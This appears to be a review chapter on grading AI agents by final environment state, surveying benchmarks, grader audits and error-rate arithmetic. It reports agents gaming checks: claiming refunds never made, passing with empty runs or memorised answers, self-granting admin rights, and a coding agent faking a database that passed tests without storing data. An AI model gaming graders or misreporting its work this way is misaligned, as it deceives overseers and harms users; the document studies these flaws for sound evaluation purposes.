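*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six small apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, which agents operate by clicking and typing. The grader compares the complete data of all the apps with the target state. The agent's reward is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise.

Ullrich and colleagues decided against rewarding an agent for imitating a human demonstration, because that would penalise other valid routes. They also rejected checking for a single change, which would pass an agent that bought the right flight but also sent the user's card details to a third party. Whole-state equality would catch that leak if the details went out in an extra message in the messenger app, but not if they went to an outside website, whose records aren't part of the apps' data. Strict equality suits OpenApps because its 15 tasks are simple,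 such as adding an item to a to-do list, and leave little room for legitimate variation.

Customer service leaves more room, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, had to write their tasks carefully. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants the option that saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The annotation lists the one correct write action, a return of the bottle, and the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The grader computes

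*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

where the first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain both figures. The agent can look up whatever it likes in any order, but it must not change anything except through that return.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps both checks and adds three more: assertions about the final state, plain-language statements about the conversation, and a test that the agent's run contains every action in the reference solution. Each task uses the checks that fit it. *UniACE* (2026), which moves both benchmarks into a common framework, describes how a sandbox replays the reference actions to build the expected database and then compares it with the one the agent left.

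### Graders that use assertions

τ²-bench grades its telecom tasks using only assertions about the state. The agent has to guide a customer, who has their own tools, through fixing a fault on their phone. For a fault caused by airplane mode, an initialization function switches the mode on, a solution function switches it off, and an assertion checks that the phone's service status is "connected". A program combines functions and assertions like these into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program also confirms that each reference solution satisfies the assertions and that the problem persists until the solution's last step, so an agent cannot pass by doing nothing. An assertion about the connection does not cover the phone's other settings, so an agent that restores service can pass even if it also has the customer change an unrelated setting.

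AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 457 APIs and a database of 101 tables, and it checks the final database of each task against hand-written assertions. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) note in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that these tests accept alternative solutions but also detect collateral changes. For a task of paying a friend, such a suite might require the right amount and recipient and forbid changes to any unrelated table. It would still need an assertion that counts payments in order to reject a second, identical one. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) audits this gap. AppWorld groups its 750 tasks into 250 scenarios, so the leaderboard *AppWorld Challenge* lists both the share of tasks passed and the share of scenarios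 in which an agent passed every test of every task.

LoWAgent covers six websites, including a shop, a railway ticket office and an airline, each in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. For tasks that change something, its grader checks that certain records exist, are absent or hold certain values, and checks the page where the agent finished. It tests for unintended changes only where the task implies that nothing else should change. Grading these state-changing tasks by records rather than wording allows the same ground truth to serve all five languages.

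### What a test for collateral changes covers

A collateral test can only find changes in the data it reads. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on old desktop software, compares snapshots from before and after the run. In its patient-record tasks, it accepts only the intended changes to rows or fields. The test covers only the files, database rows and application state that the benchmark monitors, so it misses changes to other files.

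*Agent-Diff* (2026) computes differences over the full state of its simulated business services, so nobody has to choose what to monitor. But the designer still decides what counts as state. If an agent gives itself administrator rights to get a task done, a comparison of rows misses this change. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) therefore compares roles, access rights, settings and retention periods as well as data. Before its experiments, it also planted known damage in every type of database to check that the comparison detected it. Without such a test, an empty list of differences could mean either that the agent changed nothing else or that the comparison was broken.

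### Thinkingbox

Thinkingbox is a test environment from Microsoft with a benchmark of 507 business tasks. The tasks come from five fictional companies: an online retailer, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Li and colleagues modelled the workflows on confidential support cases but invented all the people and records. Each task has initial records, a goal, tools, company policies, a simulated customer or employee, and a set of hidden checks *c*₁ to *c*ₘ. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

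*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

One failed check makes the product 0, so there is no partial credit.

In one task, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines. At the start, the booking contains no special requests and the support ticket is open. By the end, the booking must contain the request, and the ticket must be marked solved with the correct resolution code. The grader computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for the agent's database and for the expected one. If the hashes differ, it lists the fields that differ. As a second check, a language model reads the agent's last message to determine whether the agent told the guest that the preference is subject to availability. The database has no field for this information.

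Only 30 of the 507 tasks have such a question about the message. Li and colleagues added one only where the task required the agent to keep something confidential or to communicate something the records could not show, such as an outcome limited by policy. The verdict on the other 477 depends on the records alone. This avoids variation between judgments, but an agent can pass if it makes the right changes and then describes them wrongly to the customer.

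Microsoft first released results for 12 models, and the paper by Li and colleagues covers 18. Every model attempted every task 20 times, each time from the same initial records, which gives 10,140 trials per model. The repetition separates two quantities that a single average hides. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^*k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all *k* succeed. The counts of tasks show the difference directly:

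| Model | Trials passed | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same pass rate on single attempts, but Opus passed all 20 trials on nearly twice as many tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that passed 65.4% of trials would pass all 20 on about one task in 5,000. GPT-5.4 passed all 20 on 128 of 507 tasks, so much of its average comes from tasks it passes every time. Opus and Astra were even more consistent, with the same verdict in all 20 trials on about 70% of tasks.

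A task that a strong model never passes might be hard, or its expected state might be wrong. Most of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed are possible, because Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once in twenty attempts. That result is less useful in a real shop, though. The benchmark resets the database after each attempt, but in a shop each failed attempt may leave a wrong refund behind, and someone still has to work out which attempt succeeded.

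The simulated customer adds some noise to the grades, because an agent can end in the wrong state after the customer gives it a wrong detail. Two language models examined 19,390 of the customer's replies and labelled 6.3% as containing a contradiction or an unsupported claim that mattered. The true share is probably lower, because two human reviewers each confirmed only about half of the 60 flagged replies they examined. They agreed with the models on all 60 sampled replies that the models had cleared.

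### Why grade the state at all

Banerjee notes in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* that an agent can tell a customer it has processed a refund without ever calling the refund tool. A grader that reads only the conversation may pass such a run, which is the simplest reason to grade the environment's final state.

Li and colleagues measured how many failures a grader would miss if it didn't check the final state. They took 79,853 trials that 12 models had failed under the Thinkingbox checks and applied weaker tests to the same recordings. In 84.9% of these trials, the agent finished cleanly, saying in its final message that the task was done and asking nothing further. In 80.9%, it had also called a tool that changes data. In 67.2%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error, so these failures would have passed all three tests. The percentages assume that the state-based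 verdicts are correct.

The database comparison found a missing record or effect in 25.4% of the failed trials and an extra one in 43.3%. Some extra records may have been harmless, since the grader compares everything with one expected state. Even so, they were common enough to justify testing for changes the task didn't call for.

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 40 tasks in ordinary desktop applications such as calendars, email, reminders and notes. Of the runs that did not pass, 95.4% had a missing, incomplete or misdirected change in one of these applications. A run could have several faults, and 75.0% also had a formatting error, so the failed write was not always the only reason for the low score. But agents often produced plausible intermediate results without updating the application correctly.

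In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues let two models describe the changes in text instead of making them. The average score rose from 59.8 to 66.7 out of 100 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59.7 to 64.6 for Qwen3.5-Plus. Liang and colleagues conclude that grading text overestimates agents, but describing a calendar entry is also easier than creating one, so the gap reflects both lenient grading and an easier task. The Thinkingbox comparison better isolates the effect of grading because it applies different checks to the same runs.

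State grading also accepts any valid sequence of actions. In Microsoft's example, a test requires the agent in the quiet-room task to fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking and update the ticket, in that order. This test would fail an agent that read the ticket first, skipped the unnecessary profile or repeated a lookup after a temporary error. A grader that checks the final state of the booking and the ticket would pass the agent in all three cases.

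Writing the tasks is the main cost. STAGE-Claw automates this with one agent that writes each task and another that rebuilds the task's environment twice, compares the two copies and checks that the grading program can run. Each task still costs $35 to $40, takes one to two hours and needs an average of 2.67 rounds of repair before human annotators review it.

Few designers rely on the state alone. CRMAgentBench, Salesforce's benchmark for customer-management agents, also checks which tools the agent called, with what arguments and in what order, and fails a run if any check fails. One hard task requires the agent to find a campaign's identifier before looking up the campaign's return on investment, and the grader checks that the agent did not guess. The strongest model Banerjee reports passed 96% of the easy tasks and 66% of the hard ones. Banerjee calls a correct final state necessary but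 not sufficient.

### What the final state cannot show

A pure final-state grader computes its verdict from the final state *s*ₙ and the expected result *e*, so two runs that end in the same state get the same verdict even if the agents behaved differently. The problem is most obvious when the right answer is to change nothing. In a τ²-bench task reproduced in EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, a customer wants to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia and, if refused, claims that a representative has already approved it. The reference actions only look up the customer and the reservation, so replaying them leaves the database unchanged and *e* = *s*₀. An agent that checks the rules and refuses passes the comparison, and so does one that crashes before its first action. *Veritas* reports 24 tasks in τ²-bench on which a run that does nothing passes the database comparison.

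The usual remedy is to require some evidence of the refusal. EvalScope shows a cancellation task with an empty list of reference actions and a written statement that the agent should refuse. A person or program then has to judge from the conversation whether it did. LoWAgent requires the answer "N/A" when a task is impossible, but an agent that always answers "N/A" would pass every such task. A benchmark can also make the refusal change the environment's state by requiring the agent to close the complaint with a code for "not eligible".

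**Facts that the state does not record.** An agent can read another customer's order or tell a customer the wrong refund amount without changing the database, so a snapshot of the final state reveals neither error. Checking the agent's messages catches some of these errors, but a wrong answer can pass a simple check by accident. The τ-bench grader looks for "54.04" anywhere in the agent's messages, so it would accept a message that gives this figure as the saving for the wrong option. LoWAgent reduces the problem by also rejecting answers that contain certain wrong alternatives. Missed errors matter more when developers train agents on the grader's verdicts, as Li and colleagues did. Their training raised Qwen3.8-27B from 51.7% to 60.8% on Thinkingbox, but a reward that ignores the final message does not encourage the agent to make it accurate.

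Replaying one reference run produces only one expected state, but a task can have several valid end states. If the customer would accept the $80 on either of two cards and the reference run used the first, an agent that uses the second fails. Designers often respond by changing the tasks. Yao and colleagues rewrote their customer instructions to include details such as the payment method, until each task had one possible outcome. To find remaining ambiguities, they ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. Li and colleagues excluded workflows with several defensible resolutions. Both approaches make the verdicts more reliable, but the benchmark covers less of the ambiguous work that a real support desk receives.

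The alternative is to define a set of acceptable states. STAGE-Claw defines success this way, and *MAC-Bench* (2026) shows how to test a grader that is meant to accept more than one final state. For each of 12 tasks, its designers prepared six candidate results and specified the correct verdict on each. Some were legal alternatives, such as giving a person a different housing unit and changing the handover record to match. Others made the records inconsistent, for example by leaving the old unit in the handover record. A grader that checks each record separately might accept this mismatch, so the assertions also have to check that the records agree.

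Comparing end states ignores the order and timing of everything that happened in between, so it can miss the late approval in the refund example. An agent can also delete an order and recreate it, or grant itself extra rights and then remove them, and still finish in the expected state. Timestamps could reveal some of this, but a whole-state comparison has to fix the clock or ignore timestamps, because otherwise two correct runs would rarely match. The grader also reads the state only once, so it misses a refund that is still queued and a later rejection by the bank.

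The final state can show that a refund was issued without showing who issued it. Benchmarks mostly prevent this confusion. Thinkingbox, for example, gives each attempt its own copy of the records, which only the agent's tools can change. In the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, the simulated customer also has tools, so a change may not be the agent's doing. If the customer switches off airplane mode unprompted, the assertion about the connection holds even though the agent contributed nothing. Barres and colleagues reduce this risk by having the customer use tools only when the agent asks.

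*EnvOS* (2026) tests computer-using agents in environments that change while they work. It checks separately whether the target state is correct, whether exactly one commit took place, whether anything else changed, whether the workflow continued from that commit, and whether the final report is correct. Counting commits distinguishes an agent that submitted a change once from one that submitted it twice, even if both leave the same value. A company that runs a final-state grader on its live systems needs a record of commits more than a benchmark does, because staff, customers and scheduled jobs write to the same tables while the agent is working.

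## How often final-state graders reach the wrong verdict

People can test a grader by giving it complete agent runs whose correct verdicts they already know. Zhang and colleagues tested official benchmark graders this way because they wanted reliable verdicts for scoring Veritas, their system for writing verifiers. They confirmed defects in six benchmarks, and most of the defects let wrong work pass. Auditors who instead started with runs that graders had marked as failed found that some of the work was correct.

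### Testing a grader with runs of known correctness

For each task, Zhang and colleagues build a small suite of runs from the reference solution. For the $80 refund, it could look like this:

| Run | What happens in it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| reference run | the agent obtains approval, refunds $80 on the lamp order, closes the complaint and writes to the customer | pass |
| harmless variant | the same, but the agent looks up the order twice | pass |
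| near-miss | the same, but the refund is $79, or the complaint stays open | fail |
| no-op run | nothing | fail |

A grader is too strict if it fails the reference run or the harmless variant, and too lenient if it passes the no-op run or the near-miss. The near-miss is a harder test than the no-op run because only a single value is wrong or a single step is missing.

An unexpected verdict can also come from a fault in the test. The environment may not have started properly, or the supposedly wrong run may be correct after all. Zhang and colleagues therefore set five conditions, which they call gates:

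1. The grader accepts the reference run. If it doesn't because of a fault in the auditors' own setup, they exclude the task and count no defect.
2. The grader accepts some runs in the suite and rejects others. A grader that always gives the same verdict would fail here.
3. If the auditors delete one of the grader's checks, the verdict on at least one run changes. Otherwise, the suite does not test that check.
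4. A person examines every verdict that differs from the intended one and decides whether the run or the grader is at fault.
5. Three repetitions give the same verdicts.

The manual review made a large difference on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its reference solutions are scripts, so the auditors tried to produce wrong runs by damaging a script or its output, for example by cutting off the last quarter of the script or multiplying a number in a file by 1.1. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 damaged runs. The review found that 34 of these still met every requirement, because some damage was harmless, such as the loss of a line that only printed a message. The other 10 were false passes. The auditors skipped the deletion test and the repetitions on this benchmark and its science counterpart, TB-Science.

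Checking a grader against reviewers' judgments is a weaker test, especially if the reviewers can see the grader's verdict. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, had three language models label 285 runs as passes or fails. Agreement was 0.74 when the models could see the grader's verdict and 0.07 when they couldn't, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *TeamBench* therefore counts neither result as validation of the grader. It relies mainly on known correct solutions and deliberate errors, and 57 tasks, or 63% of those on the leaderboard, met its thresholds.

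### Results of the Veritas audit

The table gives the results for the five benchmarks whose graders are programs.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | customer service for an airline and a bank | 146 | 57 (39%) |
| DeepSWE | programming | 106 | 36 (34%) |
| Agents' Last Exam | professional and scientific computer work | 82 | 27 (33%) |
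| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line work | 33 | 6 (18%) |
| TB-Science 0.1 | scientific research | 39 | 3 (8%) |

The auditors started with 66 Terminal-Bench tasks and 70 TB-Science tasks, but could use only 33 and 39 of them because many reference solutions did not work in their setup.

On 89 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks, the grader had full power, meaning it accepted the reference run and the harmless variants and rejected the no-op run and every near-miss. On another 33 tasks, it rejected the no-op run but caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. An agent that skipped one required step or got one value slightly wrong would pass about half the time on these tasks. The grader did not reject a harmless variant on any task.

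The remaining 24 are the airline tasks on which a run that does nothing passes the database comparison. On one of them, the grader also checks the agent's messages for required information. The other 23 have no such check, so a run that does nothing receives full marks.

Agents' Last Exam has a separate grading program for each task. An AI agent read about 43,000 lines of this code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second agent tried to refute them, which left 158. The auditors tested 70 of these by constructing runs and scoring them with the real graders. In 36 tests the result confirmed the suspected defect, and in two it refuted it. Another 31 tests settled nothing, because the grader gave even the reference solution less than full marks, and the last one did not run. The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 tasks. The number of tasks rises to 62 if it includes those with suspected defects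 that survived review but have no confirming run. Since 36 of the 38 conclusive tests confirmed the suspected defect, the true number of affected tasks is probably well above 27.

In one of these tasks, the agent has to transfer transaction records from one system to another and assign each transaction to the right customer. The grader compares five totals but never checks the customer, so it gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". The totals were correct, but a business could not have used the data to bill anyone. A refund grader that only counted refunds and added up their amounts would make the same mistake with the desk order.

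Another grader in Agents' Last Exam checks a statistical analysis of survival times by searching the agent's script for five text patterns, without running it. It accepted a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. Other graders were too strict, including one that gave zero to a script because it didn't recognize the standard syntax of a common job scheduler. Of the 158 suspected defects that survived review, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. The rest were mostly missing checks and crashes.

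DeepSWE's graders are hand-written to accept any program that provides the requested functions. Zhang and colleagues, who consider them the strongest official graders they examined, tested them by removing one block of changes at a time from each correct patch and grading the result. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks.

MCP-Atlas, the sixth benchmark, uses a language model to compare each answer with a list of facts. When the auditors submitted the same input twice, the model's verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. The model also rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40. These errors come from a model's judgment, so they are weak evidence about graders that compare records.

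These figures count tasks, not runs. A task counts as defective whether its grader accepts an empty run or only one unusual mistake. The figures also depend on how hard the auditors looked for defects. For Agents' Last Exam, they wrote runs to exploit weaknesses they had seen in the code, while for the terminal benchmarks they damaged files without reading the tests. The 8% for TB-Science is therefore no evidence that its graders are four times as good as those of Agents' Last Exam.

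### The agent that does nothing, and the agent that already knows

In July 2025, Zhu, Jin and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist distinguishes two requirements. **Task validity** means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. **Outcome validity** means that a pass indicates success. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

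Some requests in τ-bench are impossible, and the grader counts an unchanged database as success on those tasks. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty-response agent passed 6% of the retail tasks, where few requests were impossible. Other tasks checked whether the agent's reply contained certain text from the database, so an agent could pass them by printing the whole database.

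Zhu and colleagues ask designers of graders that compare states to accept every valid end state and to test for collateral changes. The target state should also be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to match it by making a trivial change or none. The impossible tasks in τ-bench don't meet this last condition.

CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, had a related flaw. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers hidden data from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database log, but the log also records commands that never run. Agents could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, which inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. The grader detected a real change in the environment's state without confirming that the attack had worked.

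An agent may also skip the work because it already knows the answer. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks from four public benchmarks and removed the tools that every successful run had used. Two reviewers checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that about 95% had become impossible. Some runs still ended with the correct output. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand, and in 91 the agent had answered without calling any of the required tools. One likely explanation is that the models memorised answers from the public datasets during training.

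It is unclear how common this is. Cheng and colleagues' totals for correct outputs equal the number of runs in which each model failed to stop, so they do not measure correctness separately. But even a few such runs show that a grader that checks only the answer can't distinguish an order status the agent looked up from one it remembered. A designer can reduce the problem by changing the values in the records before each run, or by requiring the lookup to appear in the execution history.

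### Faulty tools and missing writes

Testing a grader on a suite of known runs can miss a faulty tool in the environment, because the reference run can contain the same fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore compares tools' behavior with their documentation.

In the airline part of τ²-bench, the tool that cancels a reservation does not release the seats. The grader produces the expected state by replaying the reference actions through the same tool, so the seats remain taken there too, and comparing it with the agent's final state cannot detect the missing change.

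The telecom part has a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. Its documentation requires the line to be active, but the code that should enforce this is switched off. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs in which the agent suspends a line, adds data to it and reactivates it. The grader gave all of them full marks, but failed all of them after the researchers repaired the tool. The experiment shows that the grader can reward this error. It doesn't show that agents often make it, because the researchers built the runs to trigger the defect, and none of the reference solutions they replayed triggers it.

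MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records, is a more serious case. When an agent sends a request to add or change a record, the environment replies that it has accepted and executed the request, but it never changes anything. The designers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but not to the agent. The grader treats the reply as evidence of the write, and it doesn't read the record back in any of the 150 tasks that require a write. Published success rates on these tasks, which go up to 71%, therefore measure whether the agent sent a request with the right content, not the share of records updated correctly.

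### Correct work that graders reject

Wrong failure verdicts are easier to find than wrong passes because developers often investigate failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 public runs that benchmarks had marked as failed and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs the grader had rejected correct work, and in 4.7% the task was broken, so no agent could have passed.

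| Benchmark | Fails audited | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The causes differ by benchmark. In WebArena, one agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the grader failed to match the answer. OSWorld's graders compare final states and missed valid alternative solutions. One of its tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that no longer worked and tests designed to block bots. WorkArena, which checks individual records and fields, did not wrongly fail any runs in the sample. That fits with precise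 record checks causing fewer disputes than text matching, but with only 24 runs, the true error rate could still be above 10%.

The reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as correct. Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer. Without screenshots, the models found fewer cases in which the grader had rejected correct work. One found 8 instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

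A grader can also become wrong when a website changes. Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and their graders look for particular elements on a page. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. This lowered one leading agent's measured success rate in that section by 28 percentage points.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes ReviveBench, a benchmark in which agents repair old software or rebuild programs from specifications. While building and auditing it, the researchers recorded 28 defects in their own graders. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. The researchers had at first blamed the agent in all but one case.

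Two of their methods would work for other graders. One is an achievability probe, in which the designer solves each test case by the method that the task prescribes and checks whether the result meets the grader's threshold. Four thresholds turned out to be too strict for the prescribed method to meet. Running the reference solution through the grader had not revealed this, since the reference answers and the grader can share assumptions.

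The other is to investigate when independent agents agree with one another but not with the reference. In one case, the grader rejected identical currency figures from three models because the reference used a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong, however. In another case, four agents agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The results differed because two parts of the benchmark handled a self-crossing shape differently.

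One of the two false passes involved a fluid simulation. The grader relied on the program's own report of its numerical error, so a 134-line program that simulated nothing could pass every check by reporting an error of zero. Liu and colleagues now recommend that graders recompute such quantities from the submitted output.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares benchmark verdicts with those of experts who read the recorded runs, a comparison that covers both false passes and false fails. The verdicts agreed on 90% of runs in the retail part of τ²-bench, 87% in MCP-Atlas, 80% in BFCL v4 and 69% in LiveMCPBench. The paper's own evaluator, Tool-Veritas (unrelated to Veritas), agreed with the experts on 401 of 420 runs. In all 19 disagreements, it failed a run that the experts accepted. It was tested on different tasks, so its 95.5% agreement does not prove that it would do better on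 the other benchmarks. Its results do illustrate that a stricter grader can avoid false passes but produce some false fails.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) covers far more tasks in less depth. Its AI auditor read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks overall and 20.6% of those from agent and tool-use benchmarks. The problems include unclear instructions and unsuitable environments as well as bad graders, and some of the reports are mistaken. When people reviewed 11 reports on seven Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, they fully confirmed 8. Removing the tasks with reported problems raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%, so agents had done worse on those tasks than on the rest. This could be because many of the tasks were impossible or had graders that rejected correct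 work, but the tasks may also have been harder.

These audits differ on which error is more common partly because they examined different kinds of runs. Zhang and colleagues constructed wrong runs and checked whether the graders passed them, while Liu and colleagues mostly investigated surprising failures. Developers will want to know why a strong agent failed an easy task, but they rarely investigate a false pass because it looks like good news. The 24 false fails and two false passes in ReviveBench are therefore weak evidence that false passes are rare.

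### Working back from the observed pass rate

If the error rates of a grader are known, simple arithmetic gives the true success rate. Let *p* be the share of runs that truly succeed, *t* the share of correct runs that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong runs that it accepts. The observed pass rate *a* is then

*a* = *p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

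Suppose that an agent passes 60% of its runs and that the grader accepts 95% of correct work. The table compares two values of *f* over 1,000 runs:

| | *f* = 0.10 | *f* = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| runs that truly succeeded | 588 | 271 |
| correct runs that passed | 559 | 257 |
| wrong runs that passed | 41 | 343 |
| all passes | 600 | 600 |
| chance that a passed run is correct | 93% | 43% |

A leaderboard would show 60% in both cases. With the first grader, the agent's true success rate is about 59%, so the two kinds of error almost cancel out. With the second grader, the true rate is about 27%, and most of the passes are false.

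The lower value of *f* is close to what Zhang and colleagues found for damaged runs on Terminal-Bench. If the 89 runs that the tests rejected were all wrong, the tests accepted 10 of 99 wrong runs. The higher value is the share of near-misses that passed on the 33 weaker τ²-bench tasks, so it does not apply to all failures, or even to all near-misses. The grader caught every near-miss on the 89 tasks with full power, which brings the average over all 122 tasks to about 13%.

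Most agents also fail in cruder ways that a grader catches more easily, such as giving up halfway. If near-misses make up a fifth of an agent's wrong runs and the grader catches all the others, *f* is 0.2 × 0.47, or about 0.09, even on the 33 weaker tasks, and the true success rate is again about 59%.

So *f* depends on the agent as well as the grader. A weak agent may crash or leave the task unfinished, while a strong one may do nearly everything right and get one value wrong. As agents improve, near-misses will probably make up a larger share of their remaining failures, and *f* will rise even if the grader stays the same. Training on the grader's verdicts also tends to raise *f*, because a near-miss that passes earns the same reward as correct work.

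The share of fails that are wrong also needs converting to get the grader's error rate on correct runs. Dong and colleagues found correct work in 10.7% of fails. With *f* = 0.10 and a 60% pass rate, that would mean *t* ≈ 0.93, so the grader would reject about 7% of correct runs. With a 20% pass rate, *t* would be about 0.59, and the grader would reject about 41% of correct runs. The rejection rate is higher for the weaker agent because it has more fails and fewer correct runs, so the same percentage of its fails is a larger share of its correct work.

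None of these audits gives values of *t* and *f* for an agent working in a real business. Dong and colleagues sampled only runs that the grader had failed, and they leave auditing passes as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues used mostly constructed runs and warn that real attempts may be harder to judge. The experts in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* read recorded runs, which cannot show whether a customer's money arrived. The share of passed runs that did not achieve what the business needed is therefore unknown. To estimate it for the refund agent, the shop would have to take a random sample of passed runs and check each one in the ledger and with the customer. It would need about 300 such runs with no failures to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of passes are wrong.

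## Software that passes its tests but does not do the job

Coding benchmarks grade an agent's code by running it. They can rarely compare it with one expected program, because many different programs do the same job correctly. SWE-bench Verified, long the usual standard for coding agents, takes its 500 tasks from open-source projects. The agent reads a report of a bug or a missing feature and writes a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The grader then runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

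### What a passing test suite establishes

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expects. If every test passes, the changed code behaves as required on the inputs tried. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to program the rule that refunds above $50 need approval. The tests try a refund of $20, which should go through at once, and one of $80, which should wait for a supervisor.

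Code that passes both tests may still be wrong on other inputs. If the agent wrote "$50 or more" instead of "above $50", only a refund of exactly $50 would reveal the mistake. The code may also follow the rule without doing what the shop meant. Two refunds of $40 on the same order would both go through, although the shop probably wanted the limit to cover the whole order. Even if the code behaves correctly, the maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, may refuse the patch. For example, it might duplicate existing code, so someone would have to make the next policy change in two places.

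All this assumes that the agent cannot alter the tests. Some graders that ran where an agent could alter them have given passing scores when the agent had solved no tasks.

### A faster database that did not store its values

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports a case that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, described at a conference. A coding agent was working on a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The agent made the store about six times faster, and the new version passed every test even though it no longer stored the data.

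*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system that uses agents to design, test and revise a database for one particular workload. After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported a sixfold jump in throughput. A human reviewer found this surprising and read the code. The benchmark computed each test value from the key and a small seed, so the agent's database kept only a 16-byte seed per key and recomputed the value at every read. The results matched what the benchmark had written, and the whole workload now fitted in memory. But the database would have lost real data such as customers' addresses, which can't be recomputed from a seed.

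In another run, the agent used each key directly as a position in a table. This worked because the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers. With text keys, two keys could land on the same position and the database would return wrong values. But if the requester knows that the database will only ever hold closely packed whole-number keys, the same code is a sensible optimization rather than a cheat. The tests don't show which it is, because they don't specify what keys the requester will use.

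To counter the first shortcut, the test puts hidden random data into the values and restarts the database or limits its memory. Jitskit also has an auditing agent that periodically inspects the code and adds tests for any shortcut it finds. With these additions, Jitskit produced databases that passed their tests and beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications tried.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

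Stoica is also among the researchers behind *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which uses the case to define two gaps. Let *R* be the written requirements and *M* the environment model, meaning the assumed conditions under which the program will run. A developer or agent revises a program *P* until an evaluator *E*, such as a test suite, accepts it:

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

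The people who asked for the program have an intent *I*, which *R* only approximates, and the program will run in the real world *W*, which *M* only approximates. A third gap is in the testing process.

| Gap | Where it lies | Example from the database or the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| requirement gap | between *I* and *R* | nobody wrote that the database must keep whatever values clients supply |
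| model gap | between *M* and *W* | the benchmark's values can be computed, but real ones cannot |
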